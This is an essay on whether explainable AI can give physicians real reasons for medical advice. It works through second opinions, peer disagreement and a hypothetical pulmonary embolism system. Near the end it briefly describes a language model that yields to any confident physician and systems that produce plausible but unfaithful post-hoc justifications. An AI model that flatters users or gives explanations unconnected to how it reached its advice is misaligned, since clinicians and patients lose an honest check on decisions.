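# Whether explainable AI can give physicians reasons, and what counts as a meaningful explanation of medical AI advice

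## Second opinions, reasons and AI advice

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who act on them. In medicine, those people mostly deal with decision support systems, which give a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Some of these systems analyze scans, some calculate the chance that a patient will get worse, and some answer questions in prose. Many are black boxes, meaning that people cannot trace how the input leads to the output, even with full access to the model.

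A physician who receives advice from an AI system is in a familiar situation, because physicians have long asked one another for their opinions. When two physicians disagree, each can ask for the other's reasons, object to them, and sometimes be persuaded. Whether a system that explains its advice could take a colleague's place in that exchange depends on what the colleague contributes to it.

### What physicians do in a second opinion

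Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, define a second opinion as a further diagnosis, or a criticism of the first one, that a physician reaches by evaluating the available evidence. Mere advice or extra information doesn't qualify. On their account, both physicians have a duty of care. The one who asks must share everything, including findings that don't fit the first diagnosis, and the colleague must work as carefully as if the case were their own.

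Kempt and Nagel classify second opinions by who initiates them. Most often, a patient who doubts a diagnosis or wonders whether a treatment is necessary goes to another physician. Sometimes the treating physician feels unsure or needs a specialist's opinion and asks a colleague, usually so informally that outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary conversation. In other cases an institution requires a second opinion. In German breast cancer screening, a second expert automatically checks the first one's diagnosis, because mammogram readings vary considerably between experts, and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy while a missed tumour delays treatment. Case conferences, where physicians from several specialties discuss one patient, also belong to this institutional type.

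The colleague may agree, may find the evidence too thin for any diagnosis, or may favour a different one. Kempt and Nagel think each outcome improves the final diagnosis, at least in theory. Agreement raises confidence, thin evidence leads to more tests, and a different diagnosis leads to more discussion. The claim about agreement is a little optimistic, since two physicians with the same training can make the same mistake.

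A second opinion may conflict with the treating physician's own. Philosophers speak of peer disagreement when equally competent people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that the two opinions then deserve equal weight, so a physician who learns that a peer disagrees should become less confident. The treating physician still makes the final decision and in most cases carries the legal liability, but must justify rejecting the second opinion. Kempt and Nagel point out in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that if a mistaken second opinion misleads the treating physician, the colleague who gave it shares the blame.

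On their account, an exchange of reasons about this particular patient settles such a conflict. A colleague's good track record is a reason to listen, but it applies equally to every case the colleague has seen, so it cannot show who is right about this one.

### The pulmonary embolism case

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses a case of pulmonary embolism built with the help of clinical experts. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, usually after travelling from a leg. In the case, a 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a subsegmental artery, one of the thin outer branches.

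The usual treatment is anticoagulation, which uses drugs to keep a clot from growing and new ones from forming but raises the risk of bleeding. The hospital in the case has used PE-TER, a hypothetical decision support system, for more than five years, and it performs about as well as clinicians. Its possible recommendations include close monitoring without drugs, full-dose anticoagulation, a shorter course, and thrombolysis, which uses stronger drugs to dissolve the clot. It can adjust its advice for patients who bleed easily. For this patient, it recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers monitoring. The patient looks stable to her and has told her about past bad experiences with anticoagulants.

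PE-TER is invented, and Pozzi and colleagues know of no real system that chooses the treatment once physicians have diagnosed an embolism, though several help with the diagnosis. The medical question is real, however. In a guideline on acute pulmonary embolism from the American Heart Association and other medical societies, Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026) recommend anticoagulation for every patient with an acute embolism who has no absolute contraindication. The randomized evidence they cite is a 1960 trial of 35 patients, in which five died without anticoagulants and none died with them. Later observational studies also support anticoagulation. But none of the guideline's 26 recommendations on anticoagulation deals separately with subsegmental clots.

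Dr. Parker can also cite support. In *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, Craciun, Avram and colleagues (2026) consider monitoring without drugs defensible for some patients with a single subsegmental clot. They rely largely on a study of 266 patients who had subsegmental clots but none in the larger leg veins, and who took no anticoagulants. Within 90 days, 3.1% had another clot, more than the investigators had expected, and the rate was higher in patients with several clots. The review *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism* calls the question one of the most debated in the field and accepts monitoring for selected low-risk patients who are likely to bleed. A trial comparing the two policies directly, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients With Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*,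 began in 2020 and was still recruiting in May 2026. The case is useful because neither Dr. Parker's position nor PE-TER's advice is obviously wrong.

### Diagnosis as inference to the best explanation

Someone had to work out why the patient was short of breath before anyone could argue about treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes the predominant way of doing this as inference to the best explanation. The physician picks the hypothesis that would best explain the symptoms and findings. This differs from deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and from purely statistical inference, which relies only on how often things occur together.

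Two conditions can be statistically associated without one explaining the other. Maung (2016), in *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses*, gives an example close to Dr. Parker's patient. People with a pulmonary embolism have calf pain more often than other people do, but the embolism does not explain the pain. A clot in a deep vein of the leg explains both. A statistical model could use calf pain to predict embolism quite successfully without representing this shared cause. For Maung, a diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms when it identifies their actual cause and the physician understands how that cause produces them. That understanding comes from medical theory, not from the diagnosis itself.

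Inference to the best explanation has a well-known weakness, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". The chosen hypothesis is only the best of those someone thought of, and the true one may not be among them. A single new fact can also overturn a hypothesis that looked excellent, as when a second look at the scan shows that the apparent clot is an artefact. A colleague can help with both weaknesses by suggesting a hypothesis nobody considered or supplying a fact that counts against the leading one. Physicians also differ in how they reach a diagnosis. According to *Selecting clinical diagnoses*, experienced clinicians should keep several strategies at hand for narrowing the candidates, including calculating probabilities and comparing explanations.

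Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree that the patient has a clot, which explains the breathlessness. This diagnosis does not settle the treatment, which also depends on how much bleeding risk is worth accepting to prevent another clot.

### Three meanings of "reason"

Suppose a human colleague also recommends the full dose, and Dr. Parker asks for the reason. She could be asking for any of three things.

Philosophers often distinguish explanatory, motivating and normative reasons. An explanatory reason is the cause of the colleague's belief. Perhaps the colleague lost a patient to an untreated embolism last month and has leaned towards treatment ever since. This may correctly explain the belief, but it gives Dr. Parker no grounds for sharing it. A motivating reason is the consideration the colleague acted on because it seemed to them to support treatment. For example, the scan shows a clot, and clots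 can recur and kill. A normative reason is a consideration that justifies treatment, whether or not anyone has thought of it. An undiscovered clot in the patient's thigh would be a reason of this kind.

When a physician reasons well, the fact that justifies the treatment is the one the physician had in mind, and having it in mind led to the recommendation. But a colleague may recommend the drug out of habit and then give a respectable argument that had no part in the decision, or may sincerely act on a misread scan.

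Kempt and Nagel observe that medical experts explain a diagnosis by citing the evidence and theories from which they inferred it, not by describing their mental pathways. So Dr. Parker's question is normally a request for the considerations the colleague acted on, offered as justification. Software can fail to provide this in two ways. A complete record of a model's arithmetic gives the causes of its output but may contain nothing a physician would recognise as a point in favour of treatment. A fluent paragraph about the dangers of clots may make excellent points that had nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answer.

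### Kinds of system and kinds of explanation

The oldest decision support systems apply rules written by people. Clinical scores work the same way, whether experts chose the points or statisticians fitted them to data and rounded them. The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI) estimates how dangerous an embolism is likely to be. As Creager and colleagues describe it, the physician starts with the patient's age in years and adds points for risk factors, such as 30 for a history of cancer and 20 for a heart rate of 110 or more. Dr. Parker's patient starts at 75, which falls in the second-lowest of five classes. A heart rate of 110 would bring the total to 95 and move the patient up a class. The old bleed and the kidney disease add no points, because the index estimates only the danger of the clot, not that of the drug. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see this omission by reading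 the list of items.

Rules can also include a physician's judgement. The Wells score, which estimates how likely an embolism is before any scan, adds 3 points if the physician thinks embolism is more likely than the other possible diagnoses. A heart rate above 100 adds 1.5 points. Given the details in the case, the 3 points for the physician's judgement would decide whether the total passes 4, the threshold for "likely".

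Physicians overrule rules like these. In the HOME-PE trial, which Creager and colleagues summarise, researchers assigned patients to one of two tools for deciding who could go home, a simplified PESI or the Hestia checklist. Clinicians overruled the simplified PESI more often. This may be because Hestia asks about bleeding risk and kidney function and has an item for other medical or social reasons to keep a patient in hospital, while the simplified PESI has none of these. The difference alone cannot prove that explanation. Thirty-day outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

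Trained classifiers and risk models are a newer kind of system. Developers give a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes, so nobody writes its rules. The resulting model may weigh thousands of features of a scan in combinations that correspond to nothing in a textbook. Most black boxes in medicine are of this kind. PE-TER, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, compares the patient's data with the data and outcomes of similar patients, and it becomes more opaque as it becomes able to process more kinds of evidence.

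Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, also learn from data, and their inner workings are at least as hard to follow as those of systems that produce risk scores. But a physician can ask a language model for its reasons, object to them, and get a reply in sentences, so it seems much more like a colleague than a risk score does.

The output of these kinds of systems could count as a second opinion only if it is a complete diagnosis based on the evidence. Kempt and Nagel use cardiologist Eric Topol's five-level scale of autonomy and exclude the two lowest levels, where software supplies background information or solves one sub-problem, because the physician is still the only one making a diagnosis.

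Explanations also come in different forms. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the model has given its output, such as a heat map of the regions of a scan that influenced the result. An interactive explanation lets the user question or challenge the system and get answers. A built-in explanation needs no separate method because the user can read the steps the system takes to reach its output, as with PESI.

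### What Dr. Parker would ask a colleague

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about what the evidence is, how much weight it deserves, and what matters to the patient. If the advice to give a full dose came from a colleague, Dr. Parker could ask and find out which kind of disagreement they had.

- Is there one clot or several, and has an expert looked at the scan again? Small defects on a CT scan are easy to confuse with artefacts, and Craciun and colleagues accept monitoring only for a single, confirmed clot.
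- Has anyone examined the veins of both legs with ultrasound? A clot there would speak strongly for treatment.
- Does the patient have cancer or another lasting cause of clots, and enough heart and lung reserve to cope with a second embolism?
- When was the bleed, how bad was it, and did anyone find and treat the source?
- How well do the kidneys work, and which drug do you have in mind? Creager and colleagues prefer the newer oral anticoagulants in mild and moderate kidney disease, but in severe disease they find it uncertain whether apixaban, one of these drugs, causes less major bleeding than the older ones.
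- Which patients are you comparing this one with?
- Why the full dose and not a short course?
- What do you make of the patient's fear of bleeding?
- What would change your mind?
- Would you put your name to this advice in the notes?

The question about comparison is central to this case because PE-TER's recommendation reflects the outcomes of stable, otherwise healthy patients, who did best on the full dose. It is doubtful that a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a past bleed belongs in that group. A colleague who had reasoned in the same way would have to justify comparing this patient with that group or abandon the comparison.

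The question about the patient's fear raises a different kind of dispute. Pozzi and colleagues note that both recommendations are cautious, because the full dose guards against another clot and monitoring guards against a haemorrhage. Two physicians could agree on every probability and still differ over which outcome to fear more, and the patient has a say in that judgement.

Anyone with access to the records could look up the answers to some of the questions, such as the one about the ultrasound. Others need someone who has weighed the considerations and can weigh them again. Pozzi and colleagues imagine Dr. Parker taking PE-TER's output into account and settling on a short course of anticoagulants. Parker could also influence a colleague, who might withdraw the advice on hearing that the bleed was recent and severe. Kempt and Nagel deny that a physician's reasons could persuade a machine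 in this way.

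## The argument that a physician cannot reason with an AI system

That denial is one step in a longer argument, which concludes that a hospital cannot simply replace the colleague who gives a second opinion with a decision support system, however accurate the system is. Kempt and Nagel set out most of the argument. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) added to it and softened one of its conclusions in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*. The argument runs as follows, in numbered steps.

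1. Physicians who disagree about a diagnosis settle the matter by exchanging reasons, and either may convince the other.
2. A system's output rests on correlations in the data it learned from, not on a causal account of the patient's illness.
3. Methods that explain the output let the physician read reasons into it. They do not show that the system reached its output for those reasons.
4. The system does not respond to the physician's reasons.
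5. So the physician can decide a disagreement with a system in favour of one side, but cannot resolve it.
6. The physician in charge carries the responsibility and may not ignore a second opinion without justification.
7. So the burden of proof shifts to the physician, who must justify rejecting advice that they can neither check nor argue with.

The systems Kempt and Nagel have in mind learn patterns from past cases, and a pattern can be reliable without identifying a cause, as with calf pain and embolism. They make an exception for simple causal decision trees, but they think these cannot handle complex diagnoses. They also know that explanation methods exist. One is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a black box with a simple formula that gives each feature of the case a weight. The formula holds only for cases similar to the patient's.

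Applied to PE-TER, LIME might show that the clot pushed the output strongly towards the full dose and that the kidney disease pushed weakly against it. Dr. Parker could read these weights as a judgement that another clot would be worse than a bleed. But the weights would look the same if the kidney disease had mattered only because it tends to come with old age. Kempt and Nagel admit that LIME's key features come fairly close to reasons. They object that the weights mean nothing until the physician brings medical assumptions to them, so the resulting explanation is partly the physician's own reasoning. They would accept that explanation as additional evidence, but not as an independent check on the physician's first opinion.

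The premise that a system does not respond to reasons is too broad, because PE-TER could respond to a new fact. If Dr. Parker entered a recent date for the patient's bleed, the recommendation might change. But PE-TER has no way of weighing a criticism of how it uses its data, such as the objection that stable, otherwise healthy patients are the wrong comparison group. Kempt and Nagel reject the idea of giving physicians controls that alter how a system interprets data, because a physician would adjust them until the output looked sensible, and the second opinion would then only repeat the first.

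It does not quite follow that a disagreement with an AI system can only be "decided but not resolved." Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians who disagree sometimes conclude that they need more evidence, and more evidence can end a disagreement with a machine too. If an ultrasound finds a clot in the patient's leg, Dr. Parker has a strong reason to treat, whatever the basis for PE-TER's recommendation. The conclusion does hold for disagreements that remain when physicians run out of useful tests, including many disputes about how to weigh one risk against another.

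The last step in the argument is that disagreement with an AI system is unfair to the physician. When two peers disagree, their opinions start with equal weight, and either physician may have to change their mind. An AI system's advice never changes in response to the physician's objections, so the physician must do all the justifying. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* likewise notes that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, even where they cannot realistically question its output.

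### Four conditions on a discursive reason

The argument relies on a demanding idea of what a colleague provides, which may be called a discursive reason. This is a consideration offered for a conclusion in a way that lets the other party question it, respond to it and get a reply. Kempt and Nagel do not define such a reason or list its conditions, but each thing they find missing in an AI system points to one. The four conditions below are reconstructed from their argument.

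- It bears medically on the conclusion. Experts defend a diagnosis with evidence and medical theory, so a bare statistical association is not enough.
- It played a part in producing the advice. A physician who asks a peer for reasons wants to know how the peer arrived at the diagnosis and how much each consideration counted.
- It is open to objection on the merits. A good objection can change the advice and a bad one leaves it standing. Controls that produce whatever output the physician prefers do not meet this condition.
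- Someone answers for it. A colleague who gives a careless second opinion shares the blame for what follows.

Advice can meet only some of these conditions. A clinical guideline usually gives medically relevant reasons that shaped its recommendations, and the committee that wrote it is accountable for them, but a physician cannot argue with the document at the bedside. Physicians still rely on guidelines, so advice can be useful without meeting all four conditions. However, a guideline is not a second opinion, because nobody on the committee has examined the patient.

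The conditions also require different kinds of evidence. A physician can often judge medical relevance by reading the explanation. Finding out whether a consideration affected the advice requires testing the model, and checking openness to objection requires someone to object. Who answers for the advice depends mostly on law and on how hospitals assign responsibility, so better software alone cannot meet that condition.

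### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel still want patients to benefit from accurate systems, so they propose a rule of disagreement. The physician makes a diagnosis first and then consults the system. If the system agrees with sufficient confidence, the physician does not need to do anything more. If the system contradicts the physician, another physician must give a second opinion. The two physicians can then exchange reasons, and both can answer for the result.

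The rule saves more work where physicians already ask for second opinions often. Suppose a second physician at one clinic checks all 1,000 scans each month. If a system takes over the check and contradicts the first physician 80 times, the second physician reads 80 scans instead of 1,000. In a clinic where physicians ask a colleague about only 50 of 1,000 cases, the same system would raise the number to 80. The extra consultations might still be worthwhile if the system catches errors that the first physician would not have suspected.

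Kempt and Nagel concede that a system that comes second cannot speed up the first diagnosis or make up for a shortage of experts, both of which people expect from medical AI. They therefore limit the rule to places that have physicians. Where there are no physicians and laypeople can use the system, they think the duty to provide care outweighs the concern about misdiagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague for a second opinion because of the colleague's excellent track record. The colleague disagrees with the first diagnosis but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think that we would not allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. They suggest that an AI system's diagnosis is in the same position.

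In the analogy, the physician loses both the discussion with the colleague and the shared responsibility. Suppose the colleague had left a careful note with the findings, the diagnosis and the argument connecting them. It would seem acceptable for the physician to check the note against the scan and, if convinced, change the diagnosis on their own responsibility. So the analogy counts against adopting a verdict because of a track record, but not against learning from reasons whose author is no longer available. It supports the rule of disagreement best when the system gives an output without reasons.

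### A weaker notion of disagreement

Kempt and colleagues later asked when a conflict between a physician and a system counts as a disagreement. In one of their breast cancer detection examples, the physician makes a mistake by copying down the wrong information about a patient's earlier cancer treatment, while the system has the correct information. In another, the system malfunctions and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who has no complaints, and it soon turns out that the system misread the images. In both cases the remedy is to follow whichever side made no error.

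In a third patient, the physician sees no cancer, but the system finds early-stage disease. Neither has made an obvious error, and the physician can see how the system might have reached its result. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement. For a disagreement to be meaningful, they argue, the physician must be able to understand how the system reached its diagnosis and read an assessment of the evidence into it. They compare a system that does not allow this to a parrot. Nobody disagrees with a parrot that repeats a sentence it has learned, because it does not represent what the sentence means.

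Kempt and colleagues want the distinction for practical reasons. A physician who feels in constant competition with a machine may stop proposing riskier diagnoses, such as rare diseases. Some researchers have suggested that a system should give advice only when its confidence clearly exceeds the individual physician's success rate, which would add to the pressure. Another physician may avoid conflict by consulting the system first and then just confirming its answer. Kempt and colleagues want physicians to be free to disagree with the system, and they give the physician the last word, including a "prerogative to be wrong".

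A physician who rejects a reasonable diagnosis from an AI system still needs reasons, just as when rejecting a colleague's diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues accept this burden of justification but call it ethical rather than epistemic, because the physician owes the patient proper consideration of all the evidence but has no duty to believe the system. This distinction changes why the physician must give reasons, but it does little to make giving them easier when the system's output is hard to interpret.

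The later notion also requires much less than a discursive reason. The system does not have to respond to objections, and the physician alone is responsible for the decision. The earlier paper ruled out LIME as a source of peer reasons because physicians have to read an assessment into its output, but under the later notion that is enough. The two papers are compatible because the earlier one sets a standard for whether a system can replace a colleague, and the later one for when a physician has to take a system's conclusion seriously.

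### Whether physicians really exchange reasons

Physicians who ask for a second opinion may not trade reasons in the way the first premise describes. Often they may want only a verdict. For example, a busy physician shows a scan to a radiologist, hears "that's an artefact" and moves on. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a specialist may identify a lesion instantly without being able to explain how, and that colleagues still rely on the report. If this is how second opinions usually work, Kempt and Nagel hold machines to a standard that people do not meet.

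The premise needs evidence about what physicians say to one another if it is meant to describe what happens in hospitals, but Kempt and Nagel rely mostly on an account of expertise as the skill of drawing conclusions from evidence and defending them to peers. The premise is more plausible as a norm. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* gives a modest version of that norm, which is that physicians should be able to trace the steps that led to their diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards.

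On that reading, the radiologist who said "artefact" has not failed. If the treating physician answers that the defect appears on three consecutive slices, the radiologist can look again and point to blurring from the patient's breathing, or withdraw the remark. This exchange was possible even though nobody needed it at first. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* also attributes part of the difference between a colleague and a model to the chance to question the colleague and hold them accountable.

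A radiologist's later reconstruction may not match what led to the conclusion, so the reasons physicians state do not always play a part in producing their advice. This partly weakens the comparison between human and AI advice. A fair test would compare AI advice with the reasons physicians actually give one another, including hasty and half-remembered ones. But physicians' openness to objection is largely unaffected, since even an expert who relies on intuition can look again when someone raises a good point.

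Another argument for the exchange applies regardless of how common it is. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people are poor judges of their own arguments but good at finding errors in other people's. If so, a physician whose colleague disagrees is more likely to notice a mistake than one who thinks alone, and would lose some of that advantage by receiving only verdicts.

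### Whether agreement needs reasons too

Under the rule of disagreement, a physician need do nothing further when the second opinion agrees with their own. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the physician has just as much to justify in that case. The physician must be able to say why they asked for help, why they chose this colleague and what they learned. More importantly, two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so neither knows whether the other has confirmed anything until they compare their reasons.

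If agreement with a machine also needs justification, and the machine cannot supply reasons, then another physician would have to review the cases of agreement too. The clinic with 1,000 scans would again need 1,000 second readings, and it would also have to run the system. Jongsma and Sand consider this loss of the expected savings a considerable reason to reject the rule.

Both sides are partly right. Agreement between a physician and an AI system can be strong evidence for a diagnosis even when they exchange no reasons, but disagreement may not show which of them is right. Suppose a diagnosis has only two possible answers, and the physician and the system each get 90 of 100 cases right. If their errors are independent, both will on average be right in 81 cases and both wrong in 1. They are therefore right in 81 of the 82 cases where they agree, or about 99%. When they disagree, each is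 right half the time.

Now suppose the same cases mislead both the physician and the system. They are wrong together in 8 cases, and each is wrong alone in 2 more. They agree in 96 cases and are right in 88 of these, or about 92%, which is hardly better than either would do alone. A system that learned from diagnoses made by similar physicians could plausibly share the physician's errors. Pozzi and colleagues warn of "false confirmation", in which a clinician and a system are both wrong and their agreement makes the clinician more certain of the mistake.

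So Kempt and Nagel can defend treating agreement and disagreement differently if the physician's and the system's errors are independent enough. The physician cannot tell from a single case whether they are, but a hospital could measure this across many cases with known outcomes. Such measurement would answer part of Jongsma and Sand's objection without a discussion of every scan, but it would not show whether the physician and the system had good reasons in a particular case.

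### Deferring to the system

A different objection is that the physician and the system are not peers. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch consider what physicians should do if AI systems become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI image should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading such images. Bjerring and Busch argue that if a system outperforms the expert in all the ways the expert outperforms the general practitioner, then, other things being equal, physicians would likewise have an obligation to align their verdicts with the system's.

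This claim is conditional and concerns future systems. Bjerring and Busch mainly argue that the obligation to follow such systems would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which physician and patient share information and deliberate together, because a physician who follows a black box has little to share. They mention possible excuses for not following the system, such as practical know-how that no system can encode, but leave these aside.

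The conditional seriously challenges the argument from peer disagreement. If one side is known to be better at the whole task, giving both opinions equal weight makes no sense. But the conditional also assumes that the system has more information than even the best physicians, and in many cases it does not. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal disease in which a system made errors in 5.5% of referral recommendations, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They note that the differences between systems and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians had the patient histories and notes they ordinarily use. Dr. Parker has spoken to her patient and seen how stable the patient is. A system without that information might be more accurate on average but give worse advice in this case.

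Pozzi and colleagues also discuss a milder argument for deferring, which applies even if the system is not superior to the physician. A dermatologist and a system might reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. The system has probably learned from the judgements of several experts, so deferring to it seems reasonable, especially for a novice. Philosophers who favour giving both opinions equal weight think the dermatologist should become less confident. Others hold that people may stand by their own carefully formed beliefs. The dermatologist cannot determine from either view which diagnosis is correct, and it is hard to find out without an explanation.

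*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that could combine the dermatologist's opinion with the system's mathematically. The clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the candidate diagnoses, and the clinic adds the two sets and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Suppose the dermatologist gives one disease 0.8 and another 0.2, and the system gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both totals are 1.0, so the diagnoses tie at 0.5 each after rescaling. If the system is slightly more confident and gives 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 0.9 and 1.1, and the system's diagnosis ranks first by 0.55 to 0.45.

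The method settles the disagreement in favour of whichever side is more confident. Deep neural networks, which are layered models common in image analysis, are often overconfident, and a physician who feels 80% sure may not be right 80% of the time. Developers can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with outcomes, which would make the calculation more defensible. Even then, the method decides the case in Kempt and Nagel's sense. If the system failed to account for the patient's medication, for example, the calculation would include that error in the average without revealing it.

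### Reasons without dialogue

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that a physician needs reasons but deny that the physician needs a dialogue, though it can help. By critical engagement they mean assessing the reasons for a recommendation, considering how they bear on one's own beliefs, and then keeping or changing one's judgement. A person can engage in this way with a friend's letter of advice, even if the two never discuss it.

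In one of their cases, a doctor prefers one treatment and a system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that the patient's ethnic group has a genetic disposition to a certain disease, and changes her mind. If she had found that the association was spurious, she could have rejected the advice with good reason. With a black box, she would have to either stick to her judgement although a more accurate source disagrees, or act against her own convictions without knowing what is wrong with them.

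Lim and colleagues also think that reasons help when the system agrees with the clinician. They imagine a nurse who has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing difficulties is going into cardiac arrest but cannot say why. A system confirms the suspicion and identifies the breathing pattern behind its prediction, so the nurse knows what to watch for next time. Here the system gives a reason to an expert who had none to state, which Kempt and Nagel's argument hardly allows for.

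This benefit depends on the explanation being accurate. Lim and colleagues count a post-hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely approximates how the original model works. They compare a system that invents plausible justifications to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision. The patient would learn nothing from this defense, because the rhetorician could have defended the opposite decision just as well. Lim and colleagues leave open whether any explanation of a powerful black box can be both accurate and simple enough to understand.

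An accurate explanation can still be medically irrelevant. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient, Hal, for whom a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy largely because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton might stand for an active lifestyle, and that Hal's doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about what he values. That conversation might be useful, but the doctor has to guess how badminton relates to palliative care, and nothing in the explanation confirms the guess. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's complaint about LIME.

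The letter to a friend and the dead colleague's note both show that people can learn from reasons they cannot reply to. But a letter's author is usually alive, so the friend can write back when circumstances change or complain if the advice was careless. Without that exchange, reasons are good for finding flaws in advice but less good for improving it. For example, Dr. Parker could examine a faithful explanation from PE-TER, discover that it had compared her patient with healthier people, and discount the recommendation. She would still not know what PE-TER would recommend with a better comparison group.

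### Disagreements that need not be settled

Pozzi and colleagues reject the search for one procedure. They examine three general policies (deferring to the system, overruling it and asking another physician) and find each appropriate in some situations but wrong as a standing rule. Deferring gives too little weight to what a clinician knows from talking to the patient. Guidelines that let a human overrule the system usually don't specify when this is justified, and a person can overrule a system that is right. The paper's example is the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

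Their first objection to the rule of disagreement is that an embolism needs prompt treatment, and waiting for another physician could harm the patient. This objection is stronger for a patient in shock than for Dr. Parker's stable patient, since asking a colleague down the corridor may take only minutes. Their second objection is harder to answer. The colleague might recommend a third treatment, such as thrombolysis, and increase the uncertainty. If the colleague agrees with Dr. Parker, the two physicians will have exchanged reasons, but PE-TER's recommendation will remain unexplained.

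Pozzi and colleagues argue that all three policies assume that someone must always resolve a disagreement, that the better authority should prevail and that agreement is harmless. They also argue that the policies treat the physician and the system as opponents. They prefer to use disagreement as a prompt for the physician to reconsider, repeat a test, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. The physician may end up with a plan that neither side proposed. Since the physician and the system often draw on different evidence, both may be partly right.

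This advice is sensible, and it corrects the impression that physicians must choose between two fixed answers. But physicians still need the system's reasons. Pozzi and colleagues want the response to depend on whether the dispute concerns the evidence, its weight or the patient's values. To tell which, Dr. Parker has to find out whether PE-TER ignored the old bleed or considered it and judged it minor. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that opacity complicates such deliberation and that explanation methods help only sometimes. The physician also has to act tonight, even if the disagreement continues, and explain that decision to the patient.

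### Premises that language models reopen

Kempt and Nagel wrote in 2021 about systems that returned a diagnosis, perhaps with a list of influential features. Their premise that explanations only let physicians read reasons into an output fits such systems well. A language model, however, can generate the explanation that the danger of a second clot outweighs the danger of another bleed, so the physician does not have to construct that reason from a set of weights. The model has still learned from patterns in data, but the data include textbooks full of causal explanations, which it can reproduce and apply. This makes medically relevant explanations much easier to produce. The stated consideration may still have played no part in producing the advice, and Lim and colleagues' rhetorician illustrates why that matters.

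The premise that the system does not respond to reasons should also be reexamined. Dr. Parker could tell a language model that it has compared her patient with the wrong group, and the model could defend the comparison or revise its recommendation. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a language model to a transparent system for this purpose. Only experiments can establish whether the model would change its advice in response to good objections and keep it in response to bad ones. If it did, a physician and a machine could resolve a disagreement in the sense that Kempt and Nagel thought impossible, and the burden of proof would no longer fall on the physician alone.

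However, their worry about adjustable controls also applies to a model that changes its answer for any confident physician, because the physician can adjust the answer by talking to it. Such a model would appear to exchange reasons while repeating the physician's first opinion. It would be less useful as a check than a system that gave its answer without discussion and never changed it.

Other parts of the argument do not depend on the technology of 2021. A system's good track record still describes its accuracy across many cases but does not show whether the system or the physician is right about a particular patient. Kempt and Nagel also hold that machines behave but do not act, and so cannot bear responsibility. Better conversational ability does not refute this claim. A language model can write that it takes responsibility for its advice, but like the colleague who died before the discussion,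 it cannot lose a licence or pay damages.

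## What makes an explanation meaningful to a clinician or a patient

A discursive reason has to be medically relevant to the conclusion, and people can disagree about whether an explanation from software meets that requirement. Suppose PE-TER's makers add a "Why?" button. Dr. Parker presses it and reads that the clot on the scan raised the score for the full dose by 0.31. This may be true and still not help her decide. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a true statement an explanation, and this one falls short of each in a different way.

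### Laws, causes and contrasts

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, a pipe bursts on a cold night because water expands as it freezes and the pipe was full and sealed. Medicine has few laws this strict. Some people with a small clot feel nothing, so nobody can deduce breathlessness from a clot. Hempel also accepted explanations from statistical laws that make the event highly probable. He explained a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection by saying that the patient took penicillin and that almost everyone who takes it recovers. But if this patient has a resistant strain, a second law makes recovery improbable. Hempel's solution was to use the narrowest class of cases that existing knowledge shows to be relevant.

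Dr. Parker's objection to PE-TER's comparison group has the same form. An explanation that cites a healthier group leaves out facts about her patient that could reverse its conclusion.

Deducing the output is also too easy a test of whether software has been explained. Once developers stop a trained network from learning, the same input always gives the same output, so anyone with the network's internal numbers can deduce every result. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, call such a deduction a complete explanation but think it would help only in exceptionally simple cases.

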